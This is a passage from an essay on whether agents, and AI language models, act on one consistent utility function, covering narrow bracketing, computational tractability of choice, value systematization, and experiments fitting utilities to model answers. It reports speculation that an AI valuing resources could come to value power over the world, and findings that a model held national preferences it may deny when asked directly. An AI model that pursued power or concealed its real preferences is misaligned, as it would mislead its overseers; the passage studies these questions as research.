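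Sripada answers that this kind of learning still uses a common currency. The size of each adjustment depends on total reward, which already combines food, safety and anything else the animal seeks. The animal uses this currency while learning, even if it doesn't when choosing. Similarly, someone who compares flats by rent alone never works out their overall value, but she may have learned this shortcut because it gives good results for little effort. In one set of studies, people planned more carefully when the stakes were higher, but only where planning improved their results. This suggests that they weighed the benefit of planning against the effort it took.

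Sripada concedes more on context effects. Suppose people are evenly split between job candidate A, who has a good personality, and B, who has a good work ethic. Adding S, who closely resembles A, takes choices mainly from A. Sripada explains this by the chooser's attention moving between the two qualities. If each quality gets half her attention, she chooses B half the time, and A and S split the other half evenly, so A's share falls from 50% to 25%. The brain can still add up evidence on a common scale, but the result depends on which quality she attends to.

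This defence keeps the common currency but gives up the consistency that expected utility theory requires. A brain could use one currency and still value the same option inconsistently, just as a shop can price everything in dollars and charge different prices for the same apple at two tills. So evidence of a common currency in the brain would not show that a person has a global utility function, and the lack of a common currency would not rule out a global function that fits her choices. Sripada thinks the evidence on how the brain chooses between strategies is far from decisive.

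### Why context-sensitivity can pay

*Do humans make good decisions?* (Summerfield and Tsetsos, 2014) discusses the view that inconsistent choices result from efficient coding, in which the brain responds more sensitively to the inputs it expects. A gauge with ten divisions has a similar trade-off. Rents of 900 and 950 dollars are a tenth of a division apart if the gauge covers 0 to 5,000 dollars, but two and a half divisions apart if it covers 800 to 1,000. The narrower range is better for comparing ordinary flats, but the same reading means a different rent on each range.

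Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, found a related benefit in discounting whichever option is weaker on the attribute a person is considering. They call this selective integration. Suppose three job candidates have these scores, all adding up to 18:

| Candidate | Intelligence | Motivation | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 9 |
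| B | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 3 |

If the chooser gives half weight to the weaker score in each comparison, A beats B by 16.5 to 13.5. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin, so her preferences form a loop.

People behaved much like this. In one experiment, 28 participants watched two sequences of nine bars and chose the one with the greater average height. The researchers built sets of three sequences with equal averages, in which each sequence was higher than the next on six of the nine bars. Participants chose the sequence that was higher on more bars 61 to 63% of the time. In another experiment, with 21 participants and candidates with three scores each, 11 people showed statistically significant loops. Only three did so on a stricter test, which Tsetsos and colleagues considered too conservative for their data.

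Discounting the weaker score on each criterion widens the gap between candidates, which helps if noise enters while the chooser is adding up the scores. Suppose one candidate scores 7, 7 and 4 and another scores 6, 6 and 3. Their totals differ by 3, but if the chooser halves the weaker score on each criterion, the totals differ by 10.5. With random errors of standard deviation 6 in the final comparison, her chance of picking the better candidate rises from about 69% to 96%.

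The method sometimes picks the candidate with the lower total. A candidate with scores of 9, 4 and 4 has a higher total than one with 4, 6 and 6, but loses by 13 to 14 after the discounting. In simulations by Tsetsos and colleagues, equal weighting worked best when there was no noise in adding up the scores. As this noise increased, it became best to discount more, because the benefit of larger differences outweighed the occasional mistakes. When noise affected the scores before the chooser compared them, the best discount moved back towards zero, because winning more comparisons was then weaker evidence that a candidate was better. Across all four experiments, people whose choices showed more noise in the adding up also tended to discount more.

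Discounting the weaker signal helps only when there is noise that the chooser cannot remove. If she could add up the scores exactly, or strengthen both signals enough that the noise no longer mattered, she would have no reason to discount the weaker one. The experimenters also judged every choice by the same standard, the average height of the bars, and discounting helped because it produced more correct answers by that standard. When the participants' choices formed loops, the sequences had equal averages, so the inconsistency did not make their answers less accurate, although a dealer who charged for each swap could have made them lose money.

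## What local and global deciding each cost

A person can lose money by deciding locally, even if her preferences contain no loop and no dealer is trying to exploit her. This can happen with just two ordinary decisions if she makes each as though it were the only one. Economists call deciding this way narrow bracketing. A broad bracketer compares every combination of options and chooses the best, which avoids the loss but can require far more computation.

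### Ten pence lost on one sheet of paper

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example in 1981. Rabin and Weizsäcker, in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, used a version in pounds. Each participant makes two choices and receives the combined result:

- The first choice is between gaining £2.40 for certain (A) and a 25% chance of gaining £10, otherwise nothing (B).
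- The second is between losing £7.50 for certain (C) and a 75% chance of losing £10, otherwise nothing (D).

Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, predicts that people avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose. Someone like this who decides separately tends to choose A and D. In the original experiment, 60% of participants did so for small real stakes, and 73% for large imaginary ones. Adding up the results gives:

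| Pair | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | gain £2.40 | lose £7.60 |
| B and C | gain £2.50 | lose £7.50 |

The chances are the same for both pairs, but every result is 10 pence better with B and C than with A and D, so anyone who prefers more money to less should choose B and C. Neither A nor D looks foolish by itself. B is worth £2.50 on average, so a person who chooses A gives up 10 pence to avoid a gamble. She then chooses D, which is the same gamble with every amount £10 lower.

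### Why almost any attitude to risk will do

Rabin and Weizsäcker proved that people who decide separately can choose a dominated combination even if they don't treat losses differently from gains, because a much more common feature of preferences is enough. A person's risk premium is the amount of average winnings she would give up to avoid a risk. If adding the same sum to every outcome of some lottery changes her risk premium, there is a pair of independent decisions in which deciding separately leads her to a dominated combination, and she can lose almost as much as the premium changed.

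For example, suppose a woman's utility from each decision is the square root of the dollars it pays. A coin toss for 100 dollars or nothing has an expected utility of 5, the same as 25 dollars for certain, so she prefers a sure 30 dollars to the toss. A coin toss between 300 and 400 dollars is worth about 348.20 to her, so she prefers it to a sure 345. Together, her choices give her 330 or 430 dollars with equal chances. The opposite choices would have given her 345 or 445 dollars with the same chances, which is 15 dollars more. This happens even though she dislikes risk in both decisions and neither involves a loss. Her risk premium is 25 dollars for the first toss and only 1.80 for the second, so she gives up expected money to avoid the first toss but not the second.

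Among people who maximise expected utility, the only ones safe from this are those whose risk premium for a lottery stays the same however much money we add to all its outcomes. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion. For a person who dislikes risk, it requires a utility function of the form $-e^{-rx}$, or a positive linear change of it, where $r$ measures how strongly she dislikes risk. If $X$ and $Y$ are the results of two independent decisions, then

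$$\mathbb{E}\big[-e^{-r(X+Y)}\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-rX}\big]\times\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-rY}\big]$$

She does best by making each factor on the right as small as possible, and she can do that one decision at a time. But few people seem to have constant absolute risk aversion. Someone who did would pay as much to avoid a coin toss for 1,000 dollars when she owned two million as when she owned two thousand. According to Rabin and Weizsäcker, economists widely agree that it is not the best description of how people choose.

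Even this attitude is safe only when the gambles are independent. Suppose a woman prefers a sure 45 dollars to a coin toss for 100. We offer her 45 dollars or a bet that pays 100 if a coin lands heads, and separately 45 dollars or a bet that pays 100 if the same coin lands tails. Deciding separately, she takes the sure money twice and gets 90, although the two bets together would pay 100 however the coin landed. Rabin and Weizsäcker use a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti to show that if gambles can be correlated, someone who decides separately is safe only if she is risk-neutral, meaning she values every gamble at its average payoff.

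An agent might try to compromise by giving most of the weight to her total and a little to each decision by itself. Rabin and Weizsäcker write such an objective as

$$w\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(x_1 + \dots + x_n)\big] + (1-w)\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[u(x_i)\big]$$

where $x_i$ is what decision $i$ pays and $w$ is the weight on the total. They prove that unless $u$ has constant absolute risk aversion, some pair of decisions leads to a dominated combination for every $w$ below 1. The result also holds if the two parts use different functions, as long as the local one lacks constant absolute risk aversion.

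Suppose an agent gives 99% of the weight to her average total winnings and 1% to the square roots of the separate payments. She will choose $49.98 over the first coin toss above, and the second toss over $349.99. Together, the opposite choices would have paid one cent more with the same probabilities. So even a small local weight can lead her to a dominated pair of choices, though in this case she loses very little.

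### How often people decide separately

Rabin and Weizsäcker ran the experiment with real money at University College London, where 28% of 53 participants chose A and D. They gave another 45 people a single choice among the four combined results, and nobody chose the one equivalent to A and D. In a survey of the American public with hypothetical dollar stakes a hundred times larger, the share choosing A and D fell from 66% to 6% when the researchers combined the results. In another survey question, it fell from 40% to 3%. Since combining the results changed only the presentation, most of these people must not have added up the results themselves.

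One set of questions did not fit this pattern. Half the respondents chose the dominated pair when the decisions were separate, and 29% still chose it when they saw the combined results. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation, so narrow bracketing probably does not account for every dominated choice in their survey.

Respondents who solved three mathematical problems made somewhat fewer dominated choices, but the difference was not statistically significant. Rabin and Weizsäcker also fitted a statistical model to the survey and estimated that about 89% of the choices were narrowly bracketed. They assumed that everyone had the same attitude to risk, which is a strong simplification.

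This kind of experiment can show that someone is not a broad bracketer, but we learn little from it about people who avoid A and D. In the version with real money, the most common pair was B and D, which a person who likes risk might choose whether or not she adds up the results. In *Revealing choice bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2024) designed experiments that could provide evidence against either narrow or broad bracketing. They split each decision into parts and paid participants according to the total. A narrow bracketer should prefer her choice in each part to the other options in that part, while a broad bracketer should prefer her total to any other total she could have reached.

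The difference can be large even without risk. Suppose a shopper wants as many pairs of one apple and one orange as possible and has 12 dollars to spend in each of two shops. Apples cost 1 dollar and oranges 2 in the first shop, and the prices are reversed in the second. If she buys as many pairs as she can in each shop, she gets four of each fruit in both and ends up with eight pairs. If she buys only apples in the first shop and only oranges in the second, she ends up with twelve.

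Ellis and Freeman tested how participants divided money between risky investments, shared money between people, and shopped for imaginary goods whose value the experimenters had fixed. In these experiments, 40 to 43% of participants chose consistently with narrow bracketing and 0 to 16% with broad bracketing, while many fitted neither pattern. After adjusting for how much behaviour each explanation would allow, they classified 74% of participants as narrow bracketers, 13% as broad and 6% as in between. Because so few were in between, Ellis and Freeman suggest that narrow bracketing is a way of simplifying decisions rather than a preference for treating them separately.

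None of these figures measures how much people lose in daily life. Rabin and Weizsäcker did not study how often harmful pairs of decisions come up outside the laboratory. They estimated that a person with the average preferences in their survey could lose about $183 in one pair of decisions with outcomes between a $1,550 loss and a $2,500 gain. They expect people to bracket more narrowly in ordinary life than in an experiment that puts both decisions on one page.

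### The cost of comparing every combination

Adding up the results is easy for two decisions with two options each, because there are only four combinations. Sixty such decisions have about 10¹⁸ combinations. A computer that checked a billion a second would need 36 years, and each extra decision would double the time. An agent who could make each decision separately would have to look at only 120 options.

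Expected utility theory requires only that an agent choose as if it had compared every combination of options. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, argue that this doesn't answer worries about computation. An agent whose choices always match the best combination has solved the problem of finding it, by whatever method. Doyle's traveller could choose well by copying a companion, but only because the companion had already chosen well.

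A problem with many combinations can still be easy if there is a shortcut. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) worked out which utility functions allow one. In his model, an agent makes many decisions, each with its own short list of lotteries, and may combine the options freely. The lotteries can depend on the same chance events, as the two bets on one coin did. Camara calls a choice rule tractable if some program can carry it out, for every possible set of lists, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of their description. This standard is generous, since a rule could count as tractable even if doubling the length multiplied the time by a million.

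His first theorem is about symmetric utility functions, for which it makes no difference which decision an amount comes from. Income from investments is an example, since a dollar from one company is as good as a dollar from another. Camara proves that maximising the expected value of a symmetric utility function is NP-hard unless the function is additively separable:

$$u(x_1, \dots, x_n) = u_1(x_1) + \dots + u_n(x_n)$$

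Utility is additively separable if it is a sum of terms that each depend on the outcome of only one decision. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a program can check quickly. For example, a program can quickly check a proposed timetable for clashes. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give us a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has proved that no such method exists, but 88% of theorists in a 2018 poll believed this assumption, known as P ≠ NP.

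### Wishes and guests

Camara proves that an agent who could always maximise such a function could also solve NP-hard problems. One problem he uses resembles planning a party where each guest has two wishes and is content if the host grants at least one. Suppose three guests want wine or music, and a fourth wants no wine or no music. If the host decides on wine and music separately, three wishes favour each and one opposes it, so the host provides both and the fourth guest is unhappy. With wine and no music, all four are content.

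With two decisions the host can try every plan, but no known method is always fast for hundreds of decisions and guests. The puzzle becomes a choice between lotteries if one guest is drawn at random and each of the host's choices pays 1 if it grants that guest a wish and 0 otherwise. If the host's utility is the largest payment she receives, her expected utility is the proportion of guests who are content. An agent who could always maximise expected utility could therefore always find the plan that leaves the most guests content. If her utility were the sum of the payments instead, the host would only have to count the wishes for and against each choice, one decision at a time.

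Camara constructed a translation of this kind for every symmetric function that is not additively separable. The result is very restrictive because, if an investor cares only about her total income, her utility is additively separable only if it is linear, which makes her risk-neutral. Constant absolute risk aversion made her problem tractable when gambles were independent, but it does not when they can be correlated.

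### Location, sunscreen and coats

Most decisions in life are not symmetric. A coat can't replace a place to live, for example. Camara's second theorem covers asymmetric decisions and allows some links between them. In his example, a consumer chooses where to live and whether to buy sunscreen and a winter coat. How useful each item is depends on the city, but within any one city, having sunscreen doesn't make a coat more or less useful.

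Suppose living in a hot city is worth 5 to her, sunscreen adds 4 there, and a coat adds nothing. Living in a cold city is worth 6, a coat adds 2, and sunscreen adds nothing. If the shops have both products, she should choose the hot city, for a total of 9 against 8, and skip the coat. If sunscreen is sold out, the hot city is worth only 5, so she should choose the cold one and buy a coat. Whether she should buy a coat depends on whether she can get sunscreen, so she can't decide on the city, the sunscreen and the coat separately.

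She can still avoid comparing every combination. For each city, she works out whether she would want sunscreen there and, separately, whether she would want a coat. Then she compares the cities with those purchases included. If she had ten cities and ten kinds of product with ten versions each, there would be 10¹¹ combinations, but she would need to make only about a thousand evaluations of single products and then compare ten cities. Camara calls this method dynamic choice bracketing.

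The method works because the products are linked only through location. To describe such links in general, Camara draws a point for each decision and joins two points with a line if the agent's utility can't be split into one part that ignores the first decision and another that ignores the second. In this example, lines join location to each product, but no line joins two products. The Hadwiger number is the size of the largest group of points, all joined to one another, that we can produce by deleting points or lines and merging joined points. In the location example, it stays the same however many products we add.

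A utility function is Hadwiger separable if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. For example, going from a thousand decisions to a million could double it. Camara proves that expected utility maximisation is intractable for any function that fails this condition. For functions that meet it, he proves that maximisation is tractable if the agent can combine options freely and quickly work out the utility of an outcome. For symmetric functions, the condition is the same as additive separability, because either every pair of decisions is linked or none is.

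The intractability result relies on the nonuniform exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the puzzle's size, even for a program given a fairly short hint prepared in advance for all puzzles of that size. Camara allows his agents such hints because a person or a designer may prepare for problems of a certain size before meeting them.

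### Doing well without a utility function

An agent whose objective is not Hadwiger separable can't maximise it exactly within the time limit. She could maximise a simpler function instead, which would keep her choices consistent with the expected utility axioms. Or she could use a method that gets close to the best result, but then her choices would fit no utility function. Camara shows that the results of these two approaches can differ enormously.

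Suppose a woman makes 100 decisions and her objective is the square root of her total winnings, which depend on one draw from 102 equally likely numbers. In each decision she chooses either a shared ticket or a private one. Every shared ticket pays 1 if either of the same two numbers is drawn. Each private ticket pays 1 if a single number that no other ticket uses is drawn.

If she replaces her objective with any sum of separate terms that increase with her winnings, she takes the shared ticket every time, because it is twice as likely to win. She then wins 100 if one of the two shared numbers comes up and nothing otherwise, so her real objective averages 10 × 2/102, or about 0.20.

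She does much better with what computer scientists call a greedy method. She makes the decisions in order, taking into account what she has already chosen and assuming that later decisions will win her nothing. She takes one shared ticket first. A second would raise her result on each of the two shared numbers from 1 to only 1.41, a total gain of 0.83, while a private ticket adds 1 on a new number. So she takes private tickets in the other 99 decisions and gets 1 on all but one of the 102 numbers, for an average of 0.99. With 10,000 decisions of this kind, the separate chooser would get about 2% of the best possible result.

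This example follows the construction in Camara's proof of what he calls the choice trilemma. For many objectives, including the square root of a total, no choice rule has all three of these properties:

- It is tractable.
- It is near-optimal, meaning that it guarantees some fixed fraction of the best possible result however many decisions there are.
- It is consistent with the expected utility axioms.

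The greedy method is tractable and guarantees at least half of the best result if the objective never falls as outcomes improve, has diminishing returns and is easy to calculate. But it breaks the continuity axiom because it gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones. Other good methods break other consistency rules. For one objective, Camara describes a partly random method that guarantees about 63% of the best result.

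The trilemma depends on the assumption that no program can solve 3-SAT quickly, even with a fairly short hint prepared for each puzzle size (NP ⊄ P/poly). This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP but weaker than the one behind the second theorem.

In Camara's combined method, the agent runs both her consistent rule and the greedy method on the same decisions and takes whichever result is better by her real objective. She never does worse than with the consistent rule alone, which answers a defender of the axioms who might object that a guaranteed fraction is a poor way to judge a method because it depends on the worst set of decisions the agent could face. She is also guaranteed at least half of the best result, but her choices no longer fit any single utility function.

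This weakens the case for consistency as a norm. The money-pump arguments showed that an inconsistent agent can make dominated choices. Camara shows that an agent with limited time may have to choose between consistency and doing well by her own objective. She still has a global objective in his model, which she needs to compare the results of the two methods. But she can no longer claim that her choices always maximise it, or any other utility function.

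### How much worst cases matter

These hardness results concern worst cases. A rule counts as tractable only if it meets the time limit on every set of decisions, and as rational only if it finds the best combination every time. Real decisions may be much easier than the puzzles in the proofs. Suppose a program takes one minute on 99% of problems and a year on the rest. Camara, in *Tractable Choice*, considers an agent who stops the program after a minute and, if it has no answer yet, picks something less good. He accepts that this may be perfectly reasonable, but points out that it does not meet the usual definition of rationality. On his view, anyone who dislikes worst-case analysis should relax that definition rather than the definition of tractability.

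This reply defends the theorems, but it doesn't show how often the hard cases come up. An agent who chooses perfectly 99% of the time may lose very little. The theorems also don't apply to a fixed number of decisions, because a program could store the best answer for any finite list of problems. They describe how the work grows with the number of decisions, so they matter most to an agent who faces many linked decisions in combinations that keep changing.

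Camara's argument applies to people even though they are not computer programs, because it assumes only that nobody can quickly solve problems that have stumped computer scientists for decades. If someone could always maximise an intractable utility function, we could use their choices to solve hard problems in science and industry.

Observing a few choices would not show whether an agent has such a function. Camara cites a result by Federico Echenique and colleagues that if any utility function fits a finite record of purchases by a shopper with a budget, then a tractable one does too. A utility function that fits an agent's past choices can therefore be easy to maximise even if the agent's real objective is not.

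Camara's theorems have been reviewed, but perhaps not fully. The work won the best student paper prize at a 2022 conference on economics and computation, and Camara presented it again in November 2024 with nearly the same abstract. A CV covering his career to at least 2023 lists the full paper as a working paper, not a journal article.

### When separate decisions are safe

The two lines of work fit together. Rabin and Weizsäcker show what an agent can lose by deciding separately, and Camara shows what it would take to avoid every such loss. An agent escapes both costs only if its utility function makes separate deciding harmless. When the agent can combine options freely, this happens under the following conditions:

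| Outcomes of the decisions | Separate deciding is harmless if |
|---|---|
| Certain amounts | more is always better |
| Independent gambles for money | risk aversion is constant |
| Correlated gambles for money | the agent is risk-neutral |
| Correlated gambles for different goods | utility is additively separable |

*Narrow Bracketing in Effort Choices* proves a related result for decisions whose outcomes add up to one total. A person's choices can't distinguish narrow from broad bracketing if and only if her preferences are additive, so that $U(X+Y) = U(X) + U(Y)$.

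Few objectives meet such conditions, because the value of one thing usually depends on what else a person has. A second umbrella is worth less than the first, a left shoe is worth little without the right one, and another 100 dollars matters less to someone whose other investments have done well. Additive separability rules out all three. Even when it holds, it is not enough if decisions draw on the same money or time, because the agent can't combine options freely. The agent then needs a price for the shared resource, and sometimes no price works, as the newspaper company's route planning showed.

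When the stakes are small compared with everything a person owns, a local rule can still come very close to the best result. Suppose a woman has 40,000 dollars and her utility is the square root of her total wealth. She should give up less than 2 cents of average payoff to replace a coin toss for 100 dollars or nothing with a sure payment. If she judges each small gamble separately by its average payoff, she loses almost nothing. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, she would choose B, which pays more on average, so she would never end up with A and D. People who choose A and D lose 10 pence because they avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose.

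For larger or more closely linked decisions, an agent should first look for a few choices that connect the rest, such as where to live, and work out the others for each possible answer. If there are too many links for that, the agent can build a combination of choices one decision at a time, given what it has already chosen, and compare the result with any other combinations it can find with little computation. Both methods need an objective that covers all the linked decisions together, but the agent only has to apply it to the few combinations it considers.

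## Whether AI models have one set of priorities

An agent may start with separate priorities for different situations, but these could merge into a single set as it learns to handle linked decisions or reflects on the purpose of its habits. Some AI researchers expect this to happen in advanced AI systems. Others have looked for a single set of priorities in today's language models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

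### Why priorities might merge

Suppose a woman camping in a forest feels alarmed whenever she hears crunching sounds at night. At first she has only the urge to be on guard. On reflection, she realises that the urge protects her from predators. She can then protect herself in ways it never prompted, such as avoiding campsites beside noisy waterfalls, teaching her child what to listen for and watching for movement in the grass. She might next treat "don't let a predator surprise you" as a clue to a wider goal, such as staying alive. In principle, she could keep finding wider goals until one covered everything she does.

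A similar argument applies to AI. Training strengthens habits that work in training, but those habits may fail elsewhere. A system that worked out what its habits were for could build new ones for new conditions, so training may favour systems that can work this out. Two goals with nothing in common, such as collecting diamonds and eating ice cream, would not merge into one idea, but the system could still pursue a weighted sum of them.

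Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes a similar process, in which an agent learns to represent its values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. In his clearest human example, utilitarianism, people who start with ordinary moral intuitions come to care mainly about welfare, and someone who once valued honesty for its own sake may begin to lie whenever lying is useful. Ngo worries that an AI system that values curiosity, new tools and stockpiles of resources might come to value power over the world.

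Ngo also gives reasons why agents might stop systematising their values early. Agents have to trade simplicity against keeping the values they already have, and people rarely feel a need to systematise their taste in food. Artificial networks are less limited in space and data than brains, so they may need simplicity less. Values can also become narrower. If a system learns to acquire resources and then trains only where money is the sole resource, it may end up valuing only money. Ngo accepts that the whole account is very speculative.

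A commenter who once held nearly the same view has moved away from it. He argues that if an agent values three things for their own sake, finding a simple idea behind all three gives it no reason to care about that idea instead. Someone who loves Alice and Bob may work to improve the economy because that helps them both, without valuing the economy for itself. Ngo replies that separate values often don't settle what to do. A person with one rule against lying and another against causing harm has no way to decide when the rules conflict, and a simpler value would provide one.

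But she could also get by with exceptions. Another commenter suggests that people settle such clashes case by case, the way a chess expert refines rules and adds special cases. This works as long as the exceptions don't undo one another. If she gives up a lot to stay honest on Monday, then gives up honesty for little on Tuesday, she loses in the same way as the trader with the apples and oranges. So linked choices create the pressure to merge values, and that pressure is weak between values that seldom compete.

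Shard theory explains values as arising from learned influences, called shards, that are tied to particular contexts. One of its defenders concedes that many minds made of shards would probably come to maximise expected utility. Suppose an agent cares about dogs and diamonds, and thoughts of dogs keep interrupting its work on diamonds. It could have more of both if the interruptions stopped, so by its own standards it should change.

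The defender calls this a mild concession because the agent would choose the utility function by its existing values. It would reject any function with foreseeably absurd results, such as filling the universe with tiny dog-like and diamond-like objects. It also wouldn't waste computation on situations it never expects to meet. A critic asks why the agent wouldn't adopt one explicit function for everything, since that would also prevent clashes in unforeseen situations. The critic adds that the agent might choose badly, or that competition might force it to choose too soon. Neither has shown what a trained system would do, and the defender's answer holds only for results the agent can foresee.

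### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a single ranking in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and told it to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they presented every pair in both orders.

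The answers varied, so the researchers fitted a model in which an outcome's utility is a random draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

$$\Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If two outcomes have means of 1.5 and 0.5 and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose the one with the higher mean 84% of the time. The researchers then checked how well the fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fit.

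The predictions became more accurate as the models got larger. Loops became rarer, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled trios formed one. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, even when the question didn't state the probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average utility of the individual candidates winning, as Jeffrey's averaging rule requires.

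In these results, one function represents a large model's answers well, which would be hard to explain if the answers were unrelated reactions. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average. However, they fitted a separate function for each of four subjects (religions, animal species, countries and policies), so their result shows consistency within each subject but not how the models trade off one subject against another. Mazeika and colleagues' list of 500 outcomes is better evidence for a common scale because it mixes subjects.

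An agent with a single utility function can still decide locally. Mazeika and colleagues found that a model's utility for $N$ units of a good, such as lives saved in one country, often closely follows a curve of the form $a\ln N + b$. Suppose a model values saving $N$ lives at $\ln N$ and answers each question as if it were the only one. It prefers saving 120 people for certain to a coin toss between saving 10 and saving 1,000, because it values the toss the same as saving 100 for certain. It also prefers a toss of the same coin between saving 10,010 and saving 11,000 to saving 10,490 for certain. Together these choices save 10,130 or 11,120 people. The opposite choices would have saved 370 more whichever way the coin landed, so the model's pair of choices is dominated even though both fit one utility function perfectly.

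### Order, wording and roles

When models had no clear preference between two outcomes, they often chose by position. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. Averaging over both orders of the options counts these answers as an even split, and Mazeika and colleagues found that this made the utilities fit much better. They conclude that giving the same letter in both orders indicates indifference.

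That is plausible, but a model with a gap in its preferences could answer in the same way. Slightly improving one outcome, like adding a dollar to the Fabergé egg, could help distinguish a gap from indifference. Mazeika and colleagues instead take a model's decisiveness as a sign that its preferences are complete. This measure is imperfect because a model with complete preferences can still be indifferent between outcomes, and forcing a model to choose hides any gaps.

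They also varied the wording, punctuation, labels and language of the questions, and put some questions after long software-engineering logs. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities from different versions of the questions correlated strongly, so the ranking doesn't depend on one particular wording. But when a list runs from an asteroid strike to a gift of ten dollars, the correlation can stay high even if many neighbouring outcomes change places.

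Finer tests use particular choices, such as an item in *Alignment Revisited* (2025) that offers a choice between a treatment programme that saves 100 people and one with a one-in-three chance of saving 300, then rewords the certain option. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the results of tests for consistent choice in language models vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. It recommends using such tests to diagnose a trained system and warns against treating them as evidence of a stable utility function.

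Mazeika and colleagues report two large effects of context. Their fitted exchange rates imply that GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet they note that it may deny preferring any country's population if someone asks directly. They also told a language model to answer as various politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. One network can therefore produce several coherent rankings, so a good fit describes the network together with its instructions. The model may still have a ranking of its own, just as an actor can answer in character and still have personal preferences.

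### From answers to work

Most of this evidence consists of stated preferences, which often diverge from behaviour, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out in its discussion of Mazeika and colleagues. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, which is far above chance when there are many paintings but leaves a large share of answers that the ranking does not explain. These answers are also stated preferences, since the model only had to name a painting.

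*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested twenty leading models from ten providers and had each model perform the task it picked. The models chose the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and all twenty had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. Because the models had to do the tasks, this is better evidence that preferences affect action, at least when a model chooses between two tasks. It doesn't show what guides a model once it has begun a task.

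Zhou and Ackerman tested that directly by having seven models each write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The instructions presented the task as a competition and said a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models then judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcome. If the models tried harder for outcomes they preferred, the texts written for those outcomes should have won more often.

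| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort against not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

Across 8,400 pairs of texts, the result for preferred outcomes is indistinguishable from an even split. The other comparisons show that the models could write better and that the judges could tell when they did. A larger gap in utility did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote essays.

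A defender of the global function could say that the models did not believe in the sponsor. The same kind of promise made their work worse when the outcome was harmful, which is evidence against this. However, training may have taught the models to hold back at any mention of harm, whether or not they believed it. The 95% confidence interval, 48.7% to 53.6%, is consistent with a small effect, and Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models available. Their conclusion that these preferences do not act as incentives is well supported for short writing tasks. They also mention work by Slama and colleagues in which preferences predicted models' donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on performance. A model's ranking may therefore guide its recommendations without affecting how hard it works.

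### Whether errors have a direction

An agent that steadily pursued one wrong goal should make errors that point the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far this is true by giving models the same task many times, usually at least thirty. They divided the errors into a consistent part, called bias, and a part that changes between attempts, called variance:

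$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

This measure of incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, for a model that always gives the same wrong answer, to 1, for a model whose errors follow no consistent direction.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks including science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors were less consistent where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder problems take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same problem. The longer half of the attempts was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were clearly less consistent.

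Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a toy experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they seemed to learn to head for the lowest point sooner than they learned to do so consistently.

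Because incoherence is variance's share of the total error, it can rise while a model improves. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, although the total error has dropped from 10 to 2 and the model's answers vary less. Inconsistent errors also don't have to come from inconsistent values. A student who only wants to pass an exam may guess at random between two answers she thinks equally likely, so her errors can vary while her goal stays the same. Variance on science questions may similarly reflect what a model doesn't know. The safety questions are more directly about values, and Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in nearly every attempt at one about being disconnected.

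Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced systems' failures at complex tasks are unlikely to serve any stable goal. Their evidence supports this for the 2025 models they tested, on tasks with a known right answer. They worry that consistent errors would dominate if developers rewarded the wrong thing, and they believe their tasks involved little of that. They found that averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to the number of answers but leaves bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world can rarely do this, because it can't undo its earlier actions.

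### What would show one function at work

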